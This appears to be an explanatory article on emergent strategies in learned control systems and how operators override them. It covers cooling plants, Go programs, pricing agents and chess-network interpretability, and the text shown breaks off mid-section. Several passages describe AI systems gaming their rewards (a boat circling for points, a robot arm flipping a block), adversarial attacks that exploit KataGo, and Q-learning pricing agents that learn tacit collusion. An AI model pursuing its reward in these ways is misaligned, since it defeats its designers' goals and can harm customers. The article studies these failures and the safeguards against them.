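# Overriding Machine Strategies That No One Designed: Safety, Control and Performance in Autonomous Systems

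## What is an emergent strategy, and what does it mean to override one?

An emergent strategy is a pattern of action that a system developed through learning or interaction and no designer specified. A robot arm may satisfy its instructions by flipping a block it was supposed to stack, or a cooling plant may run its water colder than its engineers ever did. The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the system while it runs. An override is any act, by a person or a device, that replaces, blocks or limits what the system would have done. Overriding an emergent strategy is harder than correcting an ordinary malfunction because the operator has to judge behaviour that nobody chose, that may have no obvious explanation, and that may be scoring better than the familiar approach.

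Cooling plants are convenient for studying the problem because learning systems have controlled real ones for years, and their performance, measured mostly by energy use, is easy to assess.

### How a policy comes out of a reward

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. In most large buildings, people write the policy by hand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how this is usually done, with a program of rules of thumb that sets when each machine switches on or off and its target temperature or flow. An engineer can read such a program and find the line that produced any given action.

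In reinforcement learning, engineers instead specify what the system can observe (its state), what it can adjust (its actions) and a reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase. The system then uses the reward to refine its policy by trial and error, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field. The goal is to maximize the total reward over time, commonly written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy that uses more energy now can therefore score higher overall if it saves enough later.

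Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Google and the building-equipment company Trane, built a controller for a chilled-water plant that illustrates these steps. Its state was a set of 50 measurements, and its action was a set of 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. Neural networks trained on the plant's own records predicted how much energy any combination of settings would use over the next 15 minutes. Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations and discarded any that the networks predicted would push a sensor reading past its limit. It normally chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About one time in twenty, it instead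 tried a promising but uncertain combination, which produced new data. Each day, the system retrained the networks on all the data collected so far.

Nobody writes down a strategy at any point in this procedure. The strategy follows from the reward, the limits and the data, and it is stored in the networks' numerical weights, which don't record the reasons for it. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model produces its outputs, by examining internals such as these weights. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) gives a small simulated example. A learning program set the target temperature of an office zone over three hot weekdays, with electricity prices that varied by hour. Without being told to, it learned to cool the building's mass during the cheap midday hours and let the temperature rise during the expensive ones. Engineers call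 this pre-cooling, and conventional controllers that plan ahead can do it too. A strategy can therefore be emergent even if engineers already know it, as long as the designers didn't specify it.

An emergent strategy is not necessarily a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any diagnostic sign that they have done so. This is why people are cautious about learned controllers, meaning controllers whose policies came from training and which nobody has fully verified. Full verification would require a mathematical proof, called formal verification, that the system meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

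### The reward and the result people want

The reward may measure something other than what the designers want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples of this mismatch. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In another, a program steering a boat in a racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

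This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Replacing a handwritten reward with one learned from examples does not remove the danger, because the learned reward may not account for side effects, as *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* points out.

In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a learned controller for the chilled-water valves of hotels, with a reward that combines comfort and energy. Energy use E above a target T reduces the reward in proportion to the excess. The obvious counterpart would be a bonus, β(T − E), for using less than the target, but they set β to zero because the bonus would reward a closed valve while comfort collapsed. The risk would be real because their comfort penalty stops growing once the temperature is 2 °C off, so letting the room get hotter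 beyond that point would not reduce the reward any further.

A policy can also go wrong with a sensible reward if the situations it meets in use differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Luo and colleagues encountered it constantly. Chillers lose efficiency over months as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once after a cleaning, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) put a learned controller in charge of temperature and airflow on a server floor after only a few hours of exploration. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, they name unexpected events, limited data and expensive failures as complications in such work.

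### Four kinds of override

Operators can act against an emergent strategy at four points, and the choice matters because each leaves something different behind.

Limits set before a system runs restrict the actions open to it. Luo and colleagues' controller worked under 59 constraints on its actions. At one site, each chiller's target temperature had to lie between 40 and 52 °F. The controller evaluated only combinations within the limits, so a strategy that depended on any other combination could not appear.

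A block on single commands works after the controller has produced a command and before the machinery carries it out. In the same trials, the building's ordinary management system checked each command and could alter it. Ali and colleagues use a simple clamp that limits a valve to moving at most ten percentage points in a five-minute cycle, so if the policy commands a jump from 40 to 90 percent open, the valve goes to 50. Training cannot loosen the clamp because it has no learned parameters.

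In a takeover or shutdown, the operator removes the controller from charge rather than intervening in individual commands, either by switching the machine off or by handing it to a simpler, trusted backup controller. In Luo and colleagues' system, the rule-based program took over automatically when the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no command. Either DeepMind or Trane could also disable the learned controller by hand if they were uneasy about its recommendations. After that, Trane's staff had to flip a switch to return to learned control.

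Engineers can remove a strategy by revising the reward, the data or the feedback and retraining the policy, as Ali and colleagues did in effect when they dropped the bonus for low energy use. Krakovna and colleagues note that extra human feedback can correct a system that has learned to exploit errors in a learned reward. Limits, blocks and takeovers don't change the policy, so the suppressed strategy can return as soon as the operator lifts them. Retraining is slower, though. In the Trane trials, commands went out every five minutes, while the networks changed once a day.

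### Google's data-centre cooling in 2018

The best-known early case of an operator using emergent strategies on real equipment is Google's data centre cooling, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that only recommended actions, which data centre staff then carried out. The staff learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer, but found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

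Every five minutes, the program fed a snapshot from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy consumption. The program then picked the combination with the lowest predicted consumption that met its safety constraints and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

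Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two stop individual actions. The program estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions, and each chosen action had to pass both a list of operator-defined constraints and the separate on-site check. Four concern taking control away from the program. If the system violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. The transfer was smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the plant, and conventional rules and heuristics served as a backup. A human override was always available and took precedence over anything the program did. The remaining two, continuous monitoring for violations and constant communication between the cloud and the plant, don't override anything themselves, but without them the other mechanisms would act late or without the information they need. The operators could leave AI control at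 any time, for any reason, and the on-site rules then resumed.

None of this prevented surprises, and the designers did not mean it to. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said he was amazed that the system had learned to exploit winter conditions and produce colder than normal water, which cut the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao do not explain the physics further, but Luo and colleagues, whose core algorithm was similar to Google's, later analysed what looks like a closely related strategy. A plant of this type sheds heat through chillers and cooling towers. The towers have to work harder to supply colder water, but the chillers then work less, and the best balance depends on weather, load and the number of machines running. The handwritten rules at Luo and colleagues' site held the water temperature constant, while the learned controller chose lower temperatures on average and total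 power use fell too.

Google reported that the system's efficiency improvement rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months, while the number of training examples grew severalfold. Efficiency was measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling, so these figures cover only the cooling and not the whole site's electricity use. The baseline was the same plants' performance before AI control, not conventional control running in the same season. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. The 30 percent figure is plausible, but it is the company's account of its own product, and outsiders could not check it.

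The system reached it within deliberately narrow operating limits. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that these limits gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. The size of such losses has to be measured separately.

### What later trials found

Later trials made better comparisons and mostly reported smaller gains. Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between learned and rule-based control, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The savings were about 9 and 13 percent compared with rules that engineers had tuned beforehand.

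Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller in a commercial data centre in China for over 2,000 hours during 2024. It improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent over conventional feedback control, with no safety violations. The data centre's operator trusted the controller gradually, giving it control of 4 of a room's 11 cooling units at first, then 6, then all. The strategy that emerged, running the fans slower and opening the cold-water valves slightly further, is easy to understand in hindsight. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so a fan running 10 percent slower draws about 27 percent less power, while opening the valves further uses little extra energy.

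Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a learned policy has cut fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent in one pilot region since 2021. The policy was trained in a simulator because live experiments might have overheated the servers. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a heating trial in an occupied house, with savings of 20.9 percent for a learned controller and 18.1 percent for a conventional one that plans ahead with a model. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely (2.6 to 38.3 percent against 4.4 to 30.9), and the learned controller kept the house cooler and drew three reports of discomfort.

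These percentages should not be ranked against one another or against Google's 30 percent, because they refer to different equipment, baselines and measures. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* warns against ranking headline savings in general. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller, for example, still runs only in shadow on 104 units, logging commands that nobody executes, and they claim no savings for it yet.

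### Two possible errors

An operator who faces an unfamiliar strategy can mistakenly suppress a good one or permit a bad one, and both have happened in cooling. When Luo and colleagues compared their controller's decisions with those of the rule-based program, they found several occasions on which the old program had taken an action that the new controller would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. The limits were wasting energy, so the team relaxed them with Trane's agreement. Zhan and colleagues saw the opposite danger on a small test installation, where two rival learned controllers would have looked acceptable to anyone checking only energy use, because they used less of it, but they let the air supplied to the servers exceed its temperature limit.

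A tighter limit is more likely to block both bad strategies and good ones. Krakovna and colleagues place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum and concede that no objective test separates them.

An episode from the Trane trials shows how similar the conditions for blocking a good strategy and allowing a bad one can be. The plant had to keep its supply water at or below 45 °F, as measured by a master sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the master, so setting the chiller to 45 °F produced water that the master measured at 43 °F, colder than necessary. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F. A safety rule that blocked every chiller setting above 45 °F would have prevented this good strategy. But if the master sensor had been the faulty one, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F, over the limit, while the master still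 read 45 °F.

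## Is a strange machine strategy an insight or a fault?

The 47 °F setting in the Trane trials was right with one faulty sensor but would have been wrong with another, and nobody could have told whether it was right from the setting alone. This problem is easier to study in games because they end in a result that everyone accepts.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture the opponent's stones. AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million recorded examples, then improved through reinforcement learning in games against other copies of the program. During play, AlphaGo also searched ahead, concentrating on sequences of moves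 its networks rated as promising. It won the match 4–1, as Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records.

The most famous move of the match was the 37th of game 2. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally considered too high for claiming territory. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, thought it was a mistake, according to *Move 37*, a personal web page about the game. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move fitted with earlier play. Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a human choosing the move, which measures how unusual it was rather than how good.

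AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead, according to Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*. But a conventional move in place of move 37 might have won too. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, praised Lee's reply and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame.

Later in the same game, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blatant mistake to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a chance to recover. AlphaGo chose it because it was maximizing its probability of winning, not its margin. It would take a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. The commentators were judging by territory, which usually goes with winning but is a less direct measure of the game's goal than the probability of winning.

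In game 4, AlphaGo had held a strong position for the first half when Lee wedged a stone into the centre of the board at move 78. Gu Li, another leading professional, said he had not foreseen the move. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when its estimated chance of winning was about 70 percent. That estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves, up to move 101, and resigned after 180 moves. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that AlphaGo's search, which saves effort by dropping sequences that look unpromising, had dropped the one that mattered. He wrote this before any analysis of AlphaGo's play at that point was available.

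Suppose a strong professional had sat beside AlphaGo with the power to veto any move. In game 2, the professional would have rejected move 37 on first impression, but might have let it stand after thinking for as long as Fan Hui did. In game 4, the professional would probably have allowed move 79. AlphaGo's estimate put it comfortably ahead, commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost, and the professional would have needed to find a better reply to a move that had surprised experts. The trouble was visible by move 87, and a veto might still have helped then, since An thought AlphaGo didn't make its final losing move until 105. A rule of rejecting strange moves would therefore have blocked a good move in game 2 and could easily have missed the decisive error in game 4.

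Anyone who vetoed one of AlphaGo's moves would also have had to choose another. AlphaGo was beating professionals, so a professional who overruled it often enough would have weakened it to a professional's strength.

Even after a game, it isn't always clear whether a strange move was an insight or a fault. In game 5, which AlphaGo won, Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. According to Google's summary, an early move of this kind could have been "a creative and effective new move", but DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said the program had made a bad mistake early in the game.

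### Superhuman programs that lose to weak play

Later work on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, suggests that AlphaGo's collapse in game 4 was not a rare lapse that stronger programs would outgrow. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to defeat KataGo. KataGo learns by playing against itself, whereas the attacking programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from their own side of each game, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. On the board, they could make only the moves available to any player.

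One attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9 percent of games. The researchers then added a handwritten rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result. This rule was an override of the kind that blocks single commands. The original attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version, but a new attacker trained against that version found a different flaw.

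The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then captures the whole ring. The attack succeeds less often when KataGo searches more. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games, even though the researchers estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72 percent, though over only 50 games.

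KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of such a game, and often collapses one move before the capture. An operator relying on this estimate would get no useful warning.

The attacking strategy is hard to classify. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs, so its win rate reflects a weakness in KataGo more than skill at Go. People can also copy it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

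Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the ring attack. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of training games (0.08 percent at first) from positions where the attack was under way. For the second, the researchers took an older KataGo network and, over nine rounds, alternately trained an attacker and retrained the network to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual design was the cause of the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

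| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo without a defence (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, one attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

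The defences helped somewhat. Training on ring positions stopped the original attacker completely, and the attacker that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the defended program had 4,096 visits. But new attackers kept succeeding, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender, and most of them found another version of the ring. Human players find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the retrained networks seem to have learned particular examples without the general principle. The December 2023 network also gave away two stones for no reason, an unrelated weakness that let one attacker win 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

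The vision transformer also failed, so the network's design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may not explore enough. The ring positions are legal, but KataGo seldom reached them in training, so this is a case of distribution shift. The newest KataGo network in the tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may do better or worse.

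A human veto would have been useful here, because even a far weaker player than KataGo who knew about the ring could have told its operator to rescue the stones.

### The boat that never finished

A Go program has an unusually good reward, because winning is exactly what people want from it. The boat-racing program from the previous section had a less suitable one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used the game's own score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead of finishing, the program circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

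An operator who saw only the scores would have been pleased with this strategy, but anyone who watched the race could see that it had failed. With move 37, however, watching the play misled the experts.

Designers often reward intermediate steps because a program rewarded only at the finish has little to learn from. In its article on specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) notes that these extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". For a potential-based reward, designers assign each situation s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and reward only changes in that value. Moving from s to s′ then earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor introduced earlier. If γ is 1, a boat that goes from A to B gains Φ(B) − Φ(A) and loses the same amount on the way back, so going in circles earns nothing. In the lagoon, the boat gained reward from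 the targets on every lap and never lost any of it.

OpenAI suggested training on human demonstrations as one remedy, since most people would try to finish the race. This would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon. But if AlphaGo had only imitated people, it would have had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of playing move 37. Training a system to avoid plans that people can't follow risks losing good strategies in the same way.

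OpenAI also drew a wider lesson from the boat. Designers often find it hard to capture exactly what people want from a system, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. These proxies often work well, but they sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous behaviour.

### Prices that stay high

Everyone could agree that the boat's strategy was a fault, but people may disagree about a learned strategy that benefits its owner at other people's expense.

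In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated markets in which learning programs set prices. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would produce a price of about 1.47, while firms maximizing their joint profit would charge about 1.9. In each round, each program chooses one of 15 prices, knowing only what both charged in the previous round. Its reward is its own firm's profit. The programs can't communicate, start with no knowledge of the market, and aren't told to cooperate.

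They use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values, Q(s, a), for choosing price a in situation s. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 15 prices, so each table has 3,375 entries. After earning a profit π and reaching a new situation s′, the program updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and the maximum is over the prices a′ available in the next round. The discount factor δ is 0.95 and plays the same role as γ. Each entry therefore comes to reflect the immediate profit plus the best discounted profit that can follow. The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. A session normally ends when neither program's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 rounds, and each experiment consists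 of 1,000 sessions.

The researchers measured the result with Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit under full collusion. A Δ of 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Δ averaged 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

Pricing programs can end up with high prices because they have learned to collude or because they have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues suspected bad learning in an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), where programs without memory, which cannot punish a rival, kept prices up even more than programs with memory. To tell the two apart, they let prices settle and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level,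 usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, undercutting left the first program worse off. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them value future profits much less, most of the extra profit disappeared. These results are good evidence that the threat of punishment was holding prices up.

The owner of such a program has no commercial reason to override it. The program's reward is the profit the owner wants, and the strategy increases it while customers pay more. People with a reason to object don't control the program, and antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, which these programs never make.

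Researchers disagree about how much this matters in real markets. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, sometimes millions. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning learns to collude too slowly to matter to a firm, and objects that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, finds that aggressive price-cutting cycles can replace high prices when the products are very similar. It also finds that simple handwritten rules can raise prices in markets of up to five sellers, where learning programs alone typically fail to collude, so the harm doesn't depend on an emergent strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) extends the simulations to changing demand and again finds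 collusive patterns. It mentions the rent-setting software that many American landlords buy from RealPage, but simulations of Q-learning can't establish what a commercial product does.

### What separates an insight from a fault

A high score is evidence of a good strategy only to the extent that the reward matches the goal. In Go the two coincide, so people have a reason to trust the odd moves of a program that keeps winning. In the boat race they did not match, and further training on the same score would only have made the circling more efficient. Whether a pricing strategy is an insight or a fault depends on whose goal counts, and an operator who considers only the owner's goal will classify a harmful strategy as a success.

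Past scores become a less reliable guide as situations differ more from those in training. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was excellent, but it revealed little about how the program would play in positions that ordinary opponents never created. A strange strategy therefore deserves the most trust when the reward closely matches the goal and the situation resembles those the system has handled many times. If either condition fails, a good record is weak evidence that the strategy is sound.

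Distance is often the harder of the two to judge, because an unfamiliar situation can look ordinary. Using disagreement among networks as a warning, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, is sensible, but networks with similar training can make the same mistakes. KataGo and the vision-transformer program had the same weakness despite their different designs.

An operator who is unsure can test the system, as Calvano and colleagues did by forcing a price cut. Ordinary use may not reveal a fault. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until the team trained a program to look for them.

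## How far can people come to understand a learned strategy?

Calvano and colleagues forced a pricing program to undercut its rival, which showed how the programs behave in that one case. Operators also have to make decisions about cases nobody has tested, and understanding the strategy helps with those. But "understanding" can mean three different things: predicting what a system will do, giving a reason that fits what it does, or identifying the mechanism that causes it to act.

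Luo and colleagues' controller illustrates the difference. It set a chiller to 47 °F to compensate for a sensor that read 2 °F too high. An engineer who watched the plant for a week could have predicted the setting without knowing the reason for it. Another might have explained it plausibly but wrongly, by noting that chillers use less energy when they make warmer water. To identify the mechanism, someone would have had to change the supposed cause and see whether the setting changed too, for example by recalibrating the sensor and letting the controller learn from the new readings.

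How much an operator needs to understand depends on the override. An operator who blocks a command or shuts a system down only needs to predict what will happen next and know that it is dangerous. That would have been enough to save KataGo's stones from the ring attack. An operator who lets a strange strategy run outside the conditions where it has worked needs to know the true reason it worked, because a false one is no guide to whether it will keep working. Engineers who want to remove one strategy from a network and leave the rest intact need to know the mechanism.

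### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a position. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

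They represented each concept as a vector v, a direction in the space of activations. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line of play it chose with a line it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they required that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. This vector measures something at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they instead required it to be no stronger in the chosen line than in the rejected one. They focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because these were likely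 to involve concepts that the program had learned late.

The researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept, and eliminated the 97.6 percent that failed. They chose a version that rarely made the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept's vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They dropped 27.1 percent of these remaining concepts because AlphaZero's patterns did not consistently give the better match.

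The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
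| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error is 0.12, but it is at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, so the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They had checked for this kind of general learning in the student program by training it on random AlphaZero positions, but they did not give any grandmaster random positions as a comparison.

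A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters could predict the program. Their comments show that they could also find reasons for its moves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to bring a bishop directly to the square e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, let a black pawn drive it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, while the same sacrifice loses if the bishop goes directly to e3.

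Any strong player can follow this explanation and check it on a board. Explaining what the puzzle has in common with others that illustrate the same vector is harder, and Schut and colleagues concede that the connection isn't immediately clear. A player may therefore understand one of AlphaZero's moves without knowing when to expect another like it.

Human concepts may also describe the most sophisticated parts of a network least well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior performance, accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent.

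### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further and looked for a mechanism in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The complete engine uses a separate search program to examine future moves. The researchers removed this program and studied only the network, which picks a move after one pass through its 15 layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The network might play this well by applying rules of thumb to the current position, or it might have learned to work out future moves internally.

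The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move to h4 until after Black captures the knight.

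To test this, the researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the original solution no longer looked best. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. A large change in the output means that the network relied on the information at that square. They measured the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. Patching the destination of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

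The researchers also found part of the route that the information takes. The network is a transformer, and its attention heads move information between squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control such transfers, and the researchers set only the one for this transfer to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

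Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing on information from its destination, which kept the network from computing what the rook would do there. They did the same for knights and bishops. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. They also trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the third move from the activations. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for probes on a network with random weights.

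The probe alone shows only that the information is present, but together with the interventions it makes a strong case that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues still can't describe the algorithm in full, and they deliberately chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. They also left open whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its behaviour varies greatly between positions.

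A network can contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the solution in its middle layers and then abandons it. The paper argues that learned priors, which are general tendencies to favour some moves over others, override the look-ahead. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly expected the network to play the solution. To predict behaviour from a mechanism, researchers also need to know what competes with it.

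### A circuit that could not be edited piece by piece

In Leela, removing a single connection sometimes had a large and specific effect. A circuit that Adrian Thompson presented at a conference in 1996 was much harder to analyze. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used artificial evolution to configure a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells but no clock, even though each cell responds within nanoseconds and a cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times longer.

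A program started with 50 random configurations, tried each on the real chip and scored its output. It copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49, favouring high scorers as parents and adding a few random changes. The score worked like a reward, and nothing constrained how the circuit worked. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

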